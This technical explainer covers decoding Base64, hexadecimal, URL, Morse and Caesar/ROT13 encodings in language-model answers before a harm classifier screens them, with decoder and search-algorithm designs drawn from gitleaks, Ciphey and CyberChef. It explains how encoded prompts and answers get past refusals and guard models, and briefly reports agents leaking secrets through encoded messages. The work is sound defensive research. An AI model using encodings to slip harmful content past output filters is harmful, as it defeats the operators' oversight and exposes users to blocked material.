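# Decoding Base64, ROT13 and other standard encodings in AI outputs before harm screening

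## What is an encoded output, and why decode it before screening?

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, one small chunk (a token) at a time. Companies that offer these models to the public often add an output filter, a second program that checks the model's answer for harmful content before or while the user receives it. Some output filters are little more than word lists. Others are guards, which are separate, usually smaller models that label text as safe or unsafe. Operators use guards on prompts, outputs or both.

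An encoded output is an answer that the model has written in another notation, such as Base64 or Morse code, instead of ordinary words. Suppose an operator wants to block the sentence "meet at noon". If the model writes it plainly, the filter finds the words and blocks them. If the user asks for the same answer in Base64, the model writes bWVldCBhdCBub29u, which won't be on any word list. A guard model will probably label it safe too, unless it has learned to decode such strings. The user can then paste the string into a free decoder and read "meet at noon".

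### Encodings, ciphers and encryption

People use "encoding", "encryption" and "cipher" interchangeably in everyday speech, but a filter can undo some of these transformations and not others. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines encoding as the use of a system of symbols, such as Morse code, to represent information that might originally have had some other form. Shirey advises against using "encode" to mean "encrypt", because "encoding is not always meant to conceal meaning". Encryption does conceal meaning, and a cipher is the algorithm that encrypts and decrypts. A cipher is hard to undo because its transformation varies with a value called the key, so someone who knows the algorithm but lacks the key cannot simply run it backwards.

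An encoding has no key, so anyone who recognises the scheme can reverse it. Josefsson (2006), in *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, the internet standard for these formats, warns that they hide passwords and similar information from view but provide no "computational confidentiality". The standard describes security incidents in which a user copies a network log into a problem report and reveals her password because she doesn't know the encoding doesn't protect it.

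Some ciphers are nearly as easy to reverse as encodings. A Caesar shift moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, and only 25 shifts change anything, so a program can try them all. ROT13, the shift by thirteen, is technically a cipher, but for practical purposes it can be treated as an encoding. A filter without the key can't undo modern encryption this way, because a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Decoding before screening can therefore help only with schemes that need no secret, or a secret small enough to guess.

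Five of them come up again and again:

- Base64 takes three bytes at a time (24 bits) and rewrites them as four characters of six bits each, drawn from an alphabet of letters, digits, "+" and "/". The letters "mee" are the bits 01101101 01100101 01100101. Regrouped in sixes, these give the numbers 27, 22, 21 and 37, which stand for b, W, V and l, the start of bWVldCBhdCBub29u.
- Hexadecimal writes each byte as two symbols from 0–9 and A–F. The phrase becomes 6D656574206174206E6F6F6E.
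- URL encoding serves web addresses, which cannot carry every character as it stands. It replaces a byte with a percent sign and the byte's hexadecimal value, so a space turns into %20 and the phrase into meet%20at%20noon. Ordinary letters normally stay as they are, though the scheme can express them too ("m" is %6D).
- ROT13 gives "zrrg ng abba". Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying it a second time restores the original.
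- Morse code replaces each letter with dots and dashes: -- . . - / .- - / -. --- --- -.

Reversing any of these encodings takes no skill. Josefsson's web page of the same title offers a free command-line tool for Base64, which is now part of GNU Coreutils, a standard package of basic commands. Another chatbot can also decode the text. As a control test, *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of messages hidden in model-written text, gave three large models, labelled Claude, GPT and Gemini, texts that contained literal Base64 or hexadecimal strings. Each recovered 86 or 87 of 87 Base64 messages and between 53 and 55 of 56 hexadecimal ones.

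### Decode first, then classify

The remedy is to reverse the encoding before the classifier runs. A decoder is a program that reverses one scheme, or a set of such programs run together. Each scheme produces a fairly recognisable set of characters, so the decoder searches the answer for stretches that could be Base64, hexadecimal or another encoding and applies the matching reverse step.

Decoding produces only a candidate, which may or may not be the plaintext (the readable text that someone encoded). For example, all four letters of "noon" belong to the Base64 alphabet, so a decoder that treats the word as Base64 will turn it into three meaningless bytes. A plaintext check therefore tests whether the candidate is readable language. If it passes, the classifier receives both the candidate and the original answer, and the system blocks the answer if the classifier finds harm in either. If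 the candidate itself looks encoded, the decoder can run again, up to a fixed limit called the decoding depth.

All of this happens on a copy. A user who asked for a harmless Base64 string still receives a Base64 string.

Decoding outputs first means the classifier needs no new training, because it receives the ordinary language it already handles. However, screening then depends on which encoding schemes the decoder covers.

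Web programmers learned to decode before screening long before language models. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses that goes back to 2006, describes programs that validate their input before they canonicalize it. Canonicalization means converting different written forms of the same content into one standard form. In the entry's example, a program accepts a file path only if it begins with an approved folder, "/safe_dir/". The path "/safe_dir/../" passes this check, but the two dots mean "one folder up", so the program ends up outside the approved folder. The program should resolve the path first and then check the result. The catalogue also lists a real product that searched web addresses for forbidden characters such as "<" before it decoded the hexadecimal, so sequences like %3E (the encoded ">") got through. An output filter that classifies Base64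 without decoding it first makes the same mistake.

The analogy is good but imperfect, because MITRE's rule has developers convert input to the application's own internal representation, which is known. With a model's answer, the user does the last decoding step by whatever method they like, so the filter has no single standard form to convert to. The filter's list of schemes is therefore a guess about how users will decode the answer.

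MITRE also warns developers not to decode the same input twice, because decoding it again after a check can bring back what the check should have caught. A filter that unwraps several layers avoids this risk if it finishes all its decoding before it classifies the text and then discards the decoded copy.

### How outputs differ from prompts

A decoder can process a model's prompts or its outputs. Most published experiments decode prompts, so their results may not hold for outputs.

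Unlike a prompt, which arrives whole, an output is generated token by token, often on the user's screen. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier at the AI company Anthropic that evaluates the model's tokens in batches while the model is still writing. A decoder in such a system has to work on fragments. If a batch ends after the first six characters of the Base64 string bWVldCBhdCBub29u, the decoder can recover "meet" and half the bits of the space that follows, but it needs the next batch for the rest. A system that shows text as soon as it is generated can't take back what the user has already received, but holding text back until a string is complete makes the user wait.

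Outputs are also encoded for legitimate reasons. Josefsson gives two: older systems accept only plain ASCII characters, and encoded data is easy to handle in a text editor. A programmer may ask a model for a hexadecimal constant, a link with its spaces escaped or a small image as Base64 text. The simplest defence, blocking everything that looks encoded, would cause a false alarm in each case, meaning that the filter blocks or flags harmless text. Decoding lets the filter judge the content if it is language. A Base64 image decodes to bytes that fail any plaintext check, so the operator has to decide separately how to handle them.

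The output filter is the last safeguard before a response reaches the user. If a harmful prompt gets past the prompt filter, the model may still refuse it, and the output filter may still catch the answer. Decoding prompts doesn't make up for failing to decode outputs, because a user can ask in plain English for an answer in Base64, which leaves nothing in the prompt to decode. An encoded prompt that produces a plain answer is less of a problem, because an ordinary output filter can screen the answer.

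An encoded prompt works only if the model can read the encoding, whereas an encoded output requires a model that can write it and a recipient with a computer to decode it. The recovery figures above concern reading. On writing, *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026), a study of AI agents that leak a secret through their outgoing messages, reports that the model could reliably produce five of the six encodings tested.

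Encoding an answer may reduce its quality, however. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on a set of hard science questions under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Because splitting the request may also have lowered accuracy, these figures don't isolate the effect of writing in an encoding. A model that only transcribes a finished answer into Base64 might lose much less accuracy.

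The same researchers distinguish disguised answers that make sense only to a reader who knows the conversation from those that anyone can understand without it. If a user has told the model to replace sensitive names with innocent ones, for instance, a decoder can't help because the answer is already in ordinary words. A decoder can help with Base64, which anyone can decode without seeing the prompt.

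### What researchers have found since 2023

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) showed that harmful requests which GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, leading models at the time, refused in plain English could succeed in Base64. The paper attributes this to "mismatched generalization". A model learns Base64 from the wide range of text used in pretraining, but its much narrower refusal training probably contains no Base64, so it can understand an encoded request without having learned to refuse it. Encoding the prompt mattered more than encoding the answer, though doing both was by far the most effective.

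That work measured whether the models refused and did not test a filter on their outputs, but it recommended that safety mechanisms be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A small guard that cannot read what a large model can write does not meet that standard. Adding a decoder closes part of the gap and takes little compute.

Later studies tested the guards themselves, though still on prompts rather than outputs. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) credit DecipherGuard, a 2025 system, with showing that encodings defeat guards too, and with restoring much of the lost protection by decoding the prompt before classification. They also tested two open guards, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, and neither blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher.

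They also point out that such a miss can happen because the guard's internal computation never recovers the content, or because it does and the guard still returns "safe". More safety training could fix the second problem but not the first. Their instrument could not tell which had happened with the ciphers. A decoder placed in front of the guard supplies plaintext in either case, which is a fair argument for using one before the cause is known.

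A more reassuring result comes from Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They tested attacks against the whole chain, with filters on both prompts and outputs, and found that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack they evaluated. This is a weaker comfort than it sounds, since an operator who runs one filter cannot count on having picked the right one. Zhang and colleagues accept the result but add that a high block rate does not reveal whether a filter recovered the content or reacted to the look of the attack, and the two would behave differently once the attacks change. (They found little sign that their own two guards were reacting to looks.)

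There is much less evidence on the output side. Rahman and Kim put a decoding guard on an agent's outgoing messages. It stopped the encodings it was written to reverse but missed a held-out encoding, which it had no rule for.

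## How does a program recognise and reverse a single encoding?

Scanners that search source code for leaked passwords already decode encoded text and test the results, because passwords often appear in code as Base64. In the open-source scanner gitleaks, *decoder.go* finds every stretch of text that fits one of its encodings, decodes it, and puts the decoded text in its place unless the result is unusable. One test case in *decoder_test.go* is an ordinary chat message with dGhpcyBlbmNhcHN1bGF0ZWQgc2VjcmV0 in the middle of a sentence, and the expected output is the same message with "this encapsulated secret" in that place. An output filter benefits from doing the same, because the classifier then reads the decoded words in context.

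Ciphey, an open-source tool that tries to undo encodings and simple ciphers automatically, does not look for encoded passages within a longer text. skerritt.blog's *Introducing Ares*, which describes an earlier version under another name, divides the tool into decoders, checkers that recognise plaintext, and a searcher that picks the next decoder to run. Ciphey's Base64 decoder treats its whole input as one string, so a sentence that contains Base64 fails at the first space. According to the ciphey overview, the tool also checks at the start whether the input is already plaintext, and stops if it is. This suits someone who pastes in a bare string to solve a puzzle, but a model's answer often opens with a line of English, which could be enough for the whole answer to pass as plaintext. An operator who borrowed Ciphey's decoders would have to add a step that finds the encoded passages first.

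### Base64

The 64 characters of Base64 are the uppercase letters A–Z (values 0 to 25), the lowercase letters a–z (26 to 51), the digits 0–9 (52 to 61), "+" (62) and "/" (63). To reverse the encoding, a program looks up each character's value, joins the values together as six-bit numbers and splits the result into eight-bit bytes.

If the text runs out before the last group of four characters is full, the encoder fills the group with "=" signs. Josefsson allows the encoded text to end with no padding, one "=" or two. "meet at noon" has twelve bytes and needs no padding. "meet at one" has eleven and becomes bWVldCBhdCBvbmU=, while "meet at 10" has ten and becomes bWVldCBhdCAxMA==.

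CyberChef, a data-analysis tool from the British intelligence agency GCHQ, turns these rules into a search pattern that matches one or more groups of four characters from the alphabet, optionally followed by a last group that ends in one or two equals signs. The pattern must match the entire input. To find Base64 inside ordinary text, analysts look for long runs of these characters instead. *cyberchef recipes*, a collection of such patterns, uses a minimum of 30 characters in a row, which would miss the 16-character string bWVldCBhdCBub29u.

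gitleaks' *base64.go* adds a condition: the run must contain at least one digit or symbol. This saves the scanner from trying to decode every long name in a program. A comment in the code puts the cost at about 1% of real Base64, but the figure must depend on length. If all 64 characters were equally common, a string of 22 would lack digits and symbols about 1% of the time, and a string of 16 would lack them 3.6% of the time.

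Much real-world Base64 differs from the textbook form. "+" and "/" cause problems in web addresses and file names, so a URL-safe variant replaces them with "-" and "_" and often drops the padding. Without padding, the length doesn't have to be a multiple of four, but it can't be one more than a multiple of four, because a single leftover character holds only six bits, less than a byte.

A string that contains none of those four symbols decodes the same way under both alphabets. For other strings, gitleaks tries the standard alphabet and then the URL-safe one, while ciphey chooses the standard alphabet if the string contains "+", "/" or "=". ciphey's rule fails on a URL-safe string that contains a "-" and still has its padding, because the "=" selects the standard alphabet, which has no "-". Stripping the padding and then trying both alphabets avoids the problem.

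Line breaks can also complicate Base64 decoding. Josefsson's standard forbids encoders to add them unless the format requires them. The email format MIME wraps Base64 at 76 characters, and the older PEM format wraps it at 64. Both numbers are multiples of four, so a program that decodes each line separately still gets whole bytes, 57 or 48 per line. A language model can break a line anywhere, and in that case the decoder has to join the lines first.

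Decoders also differ in how they treat characters outside the alphabet. Josefsson requires a decoder to reject the whole string unless the format specifies otherwise, whereas MIME requires decoders to ignore them. Crypto++, a cryptography library, also skips them silently, even when the programmer has picked the wrong alphabet. One of gitleaks' test strings, Z2l0bGVha3M-PmZpbmRzLXNlY3JldHM, encodes "gitleaks>>finds-secrets". A standard decoder that skips the "-" recovers "gitleaks" but garbles the rest, because every later character moves up one place.

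Josefsson's strictness makes sense for software that exchanges data, where ignored characters can carry hidden information or trigger bugs. But a user may paste the encoded string into a lenient tool, so an output filter should decode whatever that tool would. The filter still can't ignore characters outside the Base64 alphabet everywhere. If it skipped the spaces in a paragraph, it would treat neighbouring words as part of the string and misalign the four-character groups.

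A stretch cut off at the wrong place causes the same loss of alignment. If the search starts bWVldCBhdCBub29u one character late, at WVld, the first three bytes decode to "YY]" and the next two to unprintable control characters. Dropping three more characters restores the alignment and gives "t at noon", losing only the first group. A decoder can try all four possible starting points and keep whichever yields text.

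Trying other starting points also helps when the model has left out a character, because the omission misaligns everything after it. A wrong character corrupts at most two bytes.

The boundary between plain and encoded text can be hard to find. In another gitleaks test, a variable called some-encoded-secret is followed by an equals sign and a Base64 value. The variable's name also looks like Base64, because the URL-safe alphabet includes hyphens. But padding can only come at the end, so the "=" in the middle must separate the name from the value. In the expected result, only the value is decoded.

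### Hexadecimal and URL encoding

Hexadecimal writes each byte as two symbols from a set of sixteen, uses capitals or small letters, and never needs padding. Any even-length run of these symbols is therefore a candidate. The first symbol in each pair gives stronger evidence of English text, because capital letters have codes that begin with 4 or 5, small letters have codes that begin with 6 or 7, and a space is 20. In 6D656574206174206E6F6F6E, every pair begins with 6, 7 or 2. The pairs of a random string, such as a file's digital fingerprint, can begin with any of the sixteen symbols.

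Only two starting points exist, and the wrong one breaks the pattern at once: the string above would begin D6, 56, 57, 42, 06.

Every hexadecimal symbol also belongs to the Base64 alphabet, so a string can be valid in both encodings. The scanner gitleaks has a test for this that uses a3d3fa7c2bb99e469ba55e5834ce79ee4853a8a3, a string of 40 characters, the same length as a Git commit identifier. It decodes to 20 bytes as hexadecimal and 30 as Base64. Neither result is readable, and the test passes only if the scanner leaves the string unchanged.

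When a hexadecimal string holds ordinary text, decoding it as Base64 never produces ASCII text, which uses only the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. Every group of four characters in the string begins with a digit from 2 to 7. Base64 gives those digits values from 54 to 59, which start with a 1 in six-bit binary, so the first byte decoded from each group also starts with a 1, whereas every ASCII byte starts with a 0.

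A program can recognise URL encoding by a percent sign followed by two hexadecimal digits. keyhog-scanner, another program that looks for leaked secrets, converts each such sequence into a byte and copies every other character unchanged. Each sequence decodes independently, so alignment doesn't matter. However, the routine rejects its whole input if a percent sign is followed by anything else, as in "50% of users". A decoder that reads whole answers should copy a stray percent sign unchanged and continue.

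The language test is of little use here because the encoding leaves ordinary letters unchanged, so a text with only a few escaped words may read as English both before and after decoding. It makes more sense to decode every valid escape sequence and always give the classifier the result.

### Morse code

Besides dots and dashes, Morse code needs a gap between letters and a longer gap between words, which people usually type as a space and a slash. Without these gaps, NOON becomes the ten signs `-.-------.`, which can be divided into letters in 311 ways, counting only the 26 letters of the alphabet. A decoder that has lost the separators has to search the possible divisions and test which results read as language.

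Writers may also type a Morse dash as a hyphen, an underscore or a longer typographic dash, and a dot as a full stop or a raised point, so the decoder should first convert each to a standard character. It should also require several letters in a row before treating text as Morse, because ordinary punctuation can be valid Morse. For example, an ellipsis is the letter S, and the three hyphens that many chatbots use to draw a horizontal line are the letter O.

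Morse code doesn't distinguish capitals from lowercase, so "meet at noon" decodes as "MEET AT NOON". A classifier can normally read that. Losing the case matters if someone has encoded Base64 text in Morse, because Base64 treats "b" and "B" as different values.

### ROT13 and the other Caesar shifts

Base64, hexadecimal and Morse each have a recognisable form, but a Caesar shift does not, because it replaces letters with other letters. Any text can be decoded as if it were shifted, and "zrrg ng abba" has the alphabet, spaces and word lengths of an English phrase. A program can only undo the shift and test whether the result is language.

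ciphey's Caesar module does this by brute force. It produces the text for each shift from 1 to 25, leaves digits, punctuation and non-Latin characters as they are, and checks each version. It stops at the first one that passes. If none passes, it returns all 25.

With a long text, a program can guess the shift before decoding. "E" is the most common letter in English, so if "r" is the most common letter in the encoded text, the program should try a shift of thirteen.

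A short text can be a real word at more than one letter shift. Moving each letter of "frog" back three places in the alphabet gives "cold", and moving each letter of "bunny" back nine gives "sleep". A module that stops at the first success returns whichever word it reaches first.

Each extra word makes the correct shift much easier to identify. As a rough calculation, suppose a dictionary holds 4,000 of the 26⁴ = 456,976 possible four-letter strings. If letters are random, a wrong shift then turns a four-letter string into a dictionary word about 0.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 24 wrong shifts does so is about 19%. For three such words in a row under the same shift, the chance falls to about 16 in a million. Unlike a puzzle solver, a filter can also pass every plausible version to the classifier instead of choosing one.

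### How little an alphabet match proves

Any word of four, eight or twelve letters, such as "noon", fits the Base64 alphabet and fills whole groups of four characters. If the decoder allows missing padding, as it should, words of six, seven, ten or eleven letters can fit too.

The program then checks whether the decoded bytes are printable. Of the 256 possible byte values, 95 are printable ASCII characters: letters, digits, punctuation and the space. If a stretch of text isn't Base64, its decoded bytes are roughly random, and the probability that all n of them are printable is about (95/256)ⁿ.

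| Base64 characters | Decoded bytes | Chance that random bytes are all printable |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5.1%, or 1 in 20 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.26%, or 1 in 380 |
| 12 | 9 | 0.013%, or 1 in 7,500 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.0007%, or 1 in 147,000 |

A string of 16 random Base64 characters has about a 7 in a million chance of decoding to printable ASCII, so a printable result is strong evidence that the string was Base64. At four characters, a printable result is very weak evidence. The words "cite" and "also" decode to "r+^" and "j[(", which are both printable.

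Ordinary words aren't random, which helps the decoder a little. The lowercase letters g to z have Base64 values of 32 or more, which begin with a 1 in six-bit binary, so a group that starts with one of them always produces a byte outside ASCII. The decoder can therefore reject "noon", "this" and "work" by their first letter. Four random lowercase letters have a 2.8% chance of giving a printable result, about half the figure in the table.

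A program looking for hexadecimal can mistake ordinary numbers for encoded text, because every digit is a valid hexadecimal symbol. Two random digits give a printable byte 60% of the time, since any pair that begins with 2 to 7 produces one. A ten-digit telephone number therefore decodes to five printable characters with a probability of about 8%, compared with 0.7% for five random bytes. The hexadecimal pattern in *cyberchef recipes* accepts runs of ten or more symbols, so it would match every such number.

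No test can settle whether a very short string is encoded. "yes" in Base64 is eWVz, which could equally be part of an abbreviation or a product code. A minimum length keeps these cases away from the classifier, but it also misses text that someone has encoded one word at a time, because every piece is short. To catch such text, the decoder can test neighbouring pieces together. Five groups of four characters in a row that all decode to printable text are as unlikely to arise by chance as one such string of twenty (about 1 in 3 million).

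### Testing whether the result is language

*base64.go* accepts any result that consists of printable ASCII. This test is fast and, as the table shows, works well for long Base64 strings, but it is useless for Caesar shifts because all 25 versions are printable. *A Fast Method for Identifying Plain Text Files*, a note included with the compression library zlib, says that fully accurate text detection needs "heavy-duty semantic analysis" but that simple rules are satisfactory in practice. Simple rules are enough for a password scanner, since the strings it looks for are often meaningless themselves, but an output filter has to determine whether a person could read the text.

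Letter frequencies are a better guide. CyberChef counts how often each byte value occurs in the decoded data and uses Pearson's chi-squared test to compare the counts with those expected from Wikipedia text. For each byte value, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count. It then adds up these values, and a small total means a close match. The method needs a long enough sample because short texts can have letter frequencies that aren't typical of English. In "meet at noon", for example, "n" and "o" are as common as "e" and "t". The method also ignores order, so a text written backwards gets the same score as the original.

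A dictionary test handles short texts better. The version in the programming textbook Invent with Python splits the candidate at spaces and looks up each piece. It fails on languages the dictionary lacks and on scripts that don't put spaces between words. Names, misspellings and technical terms also lower the score, which matters when the harmful content is technical.

Ciphey combines several of these signals through a library whose code is in gibberish_or_not's *lib.rs*. The library gives a candidate a score between 0 and 1, made up as follows:

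- the share of words in an English dictionary, with a weight of 0.4
- the share of neighbouring characters that form common English pairs such as "th", with a weight of 0.25
- the shares of common three-letter and four-letter sequences, with weights of 0.15 and 0.1
- a bonus of 0.1 if vowels make up between 30% and 70% of the letters.

The code treats a candidate as gibberish if its score falls below a threshold. The threshold is 0.35 when the sensitivity setting is Low, 0.25 when it is Medium and 0.15 when it is High. The code lowers the threshold for short texts and raises it slightly for texts over 200 characters.

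ciphey's *Sensitivity Levels in Gibberish Detection* explains that the tool uses Low, the strictest setting, for the Caesar cipher and Medium for most other decoders. The reason, which the project's ciphey description also gives, is that a wrong Caesar shift tends to look like English and wrongly decoded Base64 doesn't. A wrong shift still has spaces, words of normal length and now and then a real word. Wrongly decoded Base64 is mostly control characters and bytes outside ASCII.

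Take a candidate of 60 characters and twelve words, three of which happen to be English. Let a fifth of its letter pairs be common ones and its share of vowels be normal, with no common longer sequences. It scores 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25. At this length the thresholds are 0.315 for Low and 0.225 for Medium, so the text fails as a Caesar result and passes as a Base64 result. (At Medium, three English words are enough by themselves in most cases.)

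Anyone who adopts the library should read its code as well as its comments. The comments on the settings describe High as requiring "very high confidence" before it accepts text as English, but High has the lowest threshold. Ciphey's documentation is consistent with the thresholds, not the comments.

Some rules override the score, and several of them would make an output filter less effective. A candidate of fewer than ten characters passes only if it is a single dictionary entry, so "at noon" fails although both words are English. At Low and Medium, the library also rejects any text whose characters are spread too evenly (an entropy above 4.5 bits per character) before checking how many words are English. The code's comments put typical English between 3.5 and 4.5. A page of program code, or instructions full of quantities and symbols, can exceed the limit even if every word is in the dictionary.

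The remaining option is a neural model. Ciphey offers an optional 500 MB classifier based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The developers claim that it raises the accuracy of plaintext detection by about 40% and reduces both false positives and false negatives, but their description cites no test. The library's code supports only part of this claim, because the classifier runs only on candidates that the simpler rules have already accepted. It can reject gibberish that the rules let through, but it can't recover readable text that they rejected.

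A filter should probably set all these tests more loosely than Ciphey does. Ciphey stops once it accepts a candidate as plaintext, so a wrong acceptance gives a wrong answer. In a filter, a wrong acceptance only sends the classifier one meaningless string, which it will usually label safe, while a wrong rejection keeps the harmful text from reaching the classifier at all. The Caesar shifts are the exception, because loosely testing 25 versions of every passage would send the classifier a lot of extra text.

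### Other languages and files

A Base64 string can decode perfectly and still fail every test above, because the content isn't English or isn't text.

UTF-8, the usual way to store text as bytes, represents each Cyrillic letter with two bytes outside ASCII, so gitleaks discards a Russian sentence even after decoding it correctly. In gibberish_or_not, a sentence entirely in Cyrillic scores zero on every component and counts as gibberish at all three settings. A guard that can read Russian would never receive the sentence. Results vary for languages in Latin script, since some of their words and letter pairs match English ones.

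One remedy is to accept any valid UTF-8 and then identify the language. Random bytes seldom match UTF-8's strict structure. Twelve random bytes form valid UTF-8 without ASCII control characters about 65 times in a million, roughly ten times as often as they form printable ASCII. CyberChef uses UTF-8 validity as one of its signals. It also compares the text's letter frequencies with those of 38 languages by default, or 245 if the user asks for extensive support.

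UTF-16, another way to store text, is common on Windows. It gives each English letter two bytes, one of which is zero, so "meet" becomes 6D 00 65 00 65 00 74 00. A test for printable characters counts half of those bytes as control characters. TruffleHog, a scanner described in Truffle Security's *secret scanning encoded and archived data*, reads UTF-16 files in both byte orders. A filter's decoder could also try reading the bytes it recovers as UTF-16 in both orders.

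Files need a different test because images and compressed archives fail every language test. Most formats begin with a fixed signature, which CyberChef uses as evidence that a decoding step was correct. The signature is also recognisable in the Base64 text, which begins with iVBOR for a PNG image and H4sI for a gzip archive.

ciphey discards this information. Its Base64 module demands valid UTF-8 and reports a failure for everything else, so a picture, a compressed document and a string that was never Base64 all produce the same result. A filter has reason to keep them apart. It could send the image to an image classifier, if the operator has one. It could decompress the archive and test the contents for language, since they may be ordinary text. The remaining bytes, such as cryptographic keys and encrypted data, contain nothing that a text classifier could judge.

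## How does it unwrap several encodings applied one after another?

When someone encodes a text twice, the encoded text doesn't show which schemes they used or in what order, so a decoder works by trial. It runs every decoding routine it has on the answer, runs them all again on each result, and continues until it finds readable text or reaches a limit.

This is a graph search in which each text is a node and each decoder is an edge from one text to another. The search starts at the model's answer, and its goal is a text that passes the plaintext check. Most decoders don't apply to a given text. For example, a hexadecimal decoder can't decode a string that contains a "z". Caesar shifts are troublesome because they apply to any text with letters in it and produce 25 new texts each time.

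### The algorithm

This pseudocode searches from a single encoded string:

```
search(start, max_depth, time_limit, stop_at_first):
    queue = [(start, 0)]
    seen = {start}
    readable = []

    while queue is not empty:
        if time_limit has passed:
            return readable, "out of time"
        (text, depth) = remove the first item from queue
        if depth == max_depth:
            continue
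        for each decoder:
            for each candidate in decoder(text):
                if candidate is in seen:
                    continue
                add candidate to seen
                add (candidate, depth + 1) to queue
                if candidate passes the plaintext check:
                    add candidate to readable
                    if stop_at_first:
                        return readable, "found"

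    return readable, "finished"
```

The queue holds the texts that still need decoding, each with the number of decoding steps that produced it. A decoder returns an empty list if the text doesn't fit its scheme.

The program records the texts it has already seen because applying ROT13 twice returns the original text. Without this record, it would alternate between the two versions until it hit the depth limit, rerunning every other decoder each time. Trying all 25 Caesar shifts would repeat even more work, because two shifts in a row amount to one shift or none. The 625 ways of applying two shifts therefore yield only the original text and the 25 texts the program already has.

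Among the common schemes, only letter shifts such as ROT13 can make repeated decoding loop forever. Base64 decoding shortens a text by a quarter, hexadecimal decoding halves it, and URL and Morse decoding also shorten it, so any chain of these ends. Reversing the order of the letters keeps the length the same and loops as ROT13 does.

According to the description of its search, Ciphey never applies a self-inverse decoder twice in a row. This saves some work but can't replace a record of texts already seen, because reversing a text, applying ROT13, reversing it again and applying ROT13 again restores the original text without using the same decoder twice in a row.

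The record can also make the program miss the plaintext if the search doesn't go level by level. Suppose the program first reaches some text in three steps and later finds a way to reach it in one. It skips the shorter route because the text is already in the record, and the depth limit may then cut the search off before it gets from that text to the plaintext. The program can avoid this by storing the smallest depth with each text and putting the text back in the queue when it finds a shorter route.

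### A worked example

The example string enJyZyBuZyBhYmJh has sixteen letters, so it fits the Base64 alphabet and fills whole groups of four. It can't be hexadecimal, URL encoding or Morse, so only the Base64 decoder and the Caesar shifts apply. The table shows the part of the search that involves Base64 and ROT13.

| Steps | Decoders applied | Result | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base64 | zrrg ng abba | Printable but not English, so it stays in the queue |
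| 1 | ROT13 | raWlMlOhMlOuLzWu | Valid Base64, so it stays in the queue |
| 2 | Base64, ROT13 | meet at noon | Passes the plaintext check |
| 2 | ROT13, ROT13 | enJyZyBuZyBhYmJh | Already in the record |
| 2 | ROT13, Base64 | AD A5 A5 32 53 A1 32 53 AE 2F 35 AE (bytes) | Half the bytes lie outside ASCII, so the decoder rejects it |

After the language test rejects "zrrg ng abba", the search tries all 25 shifts. Two of the wrong shifts produce a four-letter English word. Shifting the letters forward by three gives "cuuj qj deed", and shifting them back by three gives "wood kd xyyx". Only the shift by thirteen turns all three words into English.

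The alphabet test can't rule out the wrong branch, which applies ROT13 first. A Caesar shift turns letters into other letters, so raWlMlOhMlOuLzWu is as valid a Base64 string as the original, and so are the other 24 shifted versions. The program has to decode each one and inspect the bytes. This rules out the ROT13 version, because its first byte is AD, which can't start a character in UTF-8. But moving each letter of the original string back by one place gives dmIxYxAtYxAgXlIg, which decodes to ten printable characters and two control characters. This is valid UTF-8, so a decoder that checks nothing else would return it, and the search would continue from there.

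### Breadth-first search and A*

The pseudocode takes texts from the queue in the order they arrived, which makes it a breadth-first search. It tries every text one decoding step from the AI's output before any text two steps away, so the first plaintext it finds is the one under the fewest layers of encoding. It doesn't need to rank branches, but it spends as much effort on hopeless ones as on promising ones.

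skerritt.blog's article on Ares, the rewrite that has since taken over the name Ciphey, gives an extreme case. The original program took two seconds to undo a string that someone had encoded in Base64 42 times, because its search learned that Base64 kept working and went on trying it. The rewrite was much faster at individual decodings, but it searched breadth-first and couldn't solve the same string in a reasonable time. skerritt.blog also blames decoders that should have failed and didn't. The new Base64 decoder returned some data even for input that wasn't Base64, and every such result became another branch. This is a real drawback of the lenient decoding that an output filter otherwise wants.

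No filter will have to decode 42 layers, though, because each layer of Base64 makes the text a third longer. A model would have to write more than 170,000 characters for each character of the message.

A* search replaces the simple queue with a priority queue. It gives each text a score f = g + h, where g is the number of steps so far and h estimates the steps remaining, and always takes the text with the lowest score next. If h never overestimates, A* always finds the shortest route, but a filter only needs to reach the plaintext by some route. If the filter has time to search everything down to the depth limit, both methods examine the same texts, so the order doesn't affect what it catches. Ranking helps when a time limit may stop the search early.

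### How Ciphey searches

Ciphey uses A*, with one exception: it runs very fast decoders such as Base64 first on every text, whatever the ranking. For the rest, h is the product of six numbers:

- a base score between 0 and 1 from a program that guesses which cipher produced the text, or a random number between 0.5 and 1 if no pattern fits
- 1.25 if the latest step rarely goes together with the cipher that the text now resembles, and 1 otherwise (Base64 on top of Base64 counts as common)
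- 2 − r, where r is the success rate of the latest decoder
- 3 − 2p, where p is a fixed popularity rating, such as 1.0 for Base64, hexadecimal and ROT13, 0.8 for Base32 and 0.1 for Citrix CTX1
- 2 − q, where q measures how close the text is to 100 characters long
- 1 if every character is printable, and 1 + e^(100u) if a share u of them is not.

The last factor has the largest effect on the score. In the worked example, decoding dmIxYxAtYxAgXlIg gives twelve characters, two of them unprintable. This multiplies the score by about 17 million and sends the text to the back of the queue, whereas breadth-first search would treat it like any other text.

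The other factors are less convincing. The length factor is 1.098 for "zrrg ng abba" and 1.093 for raWlMlOhMlOuLzWu, so it slightly favours the wrong branch. For texts of up to 5,000 characters, q is 1 − |l − 100|/900, where l is the length. A text of 2,000 characters gets a factor of 3.1 and one of 5,000 gets 6.4, but one of 5,001 gets only 1.7, because q is fixed at 0.3 above 5,000. These numbers may suit the short strings in puzzles, but a model's answer often runs to thousands of characters.

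In ciphey's source code, a decoder counts as successful whenever it produces a new text of more than two characters, even if that text doesn't lead to the plaintext. A Caesar shift almost always meets this test, so a high success rate doesn't mean that a decoder often helps find the plaintext.

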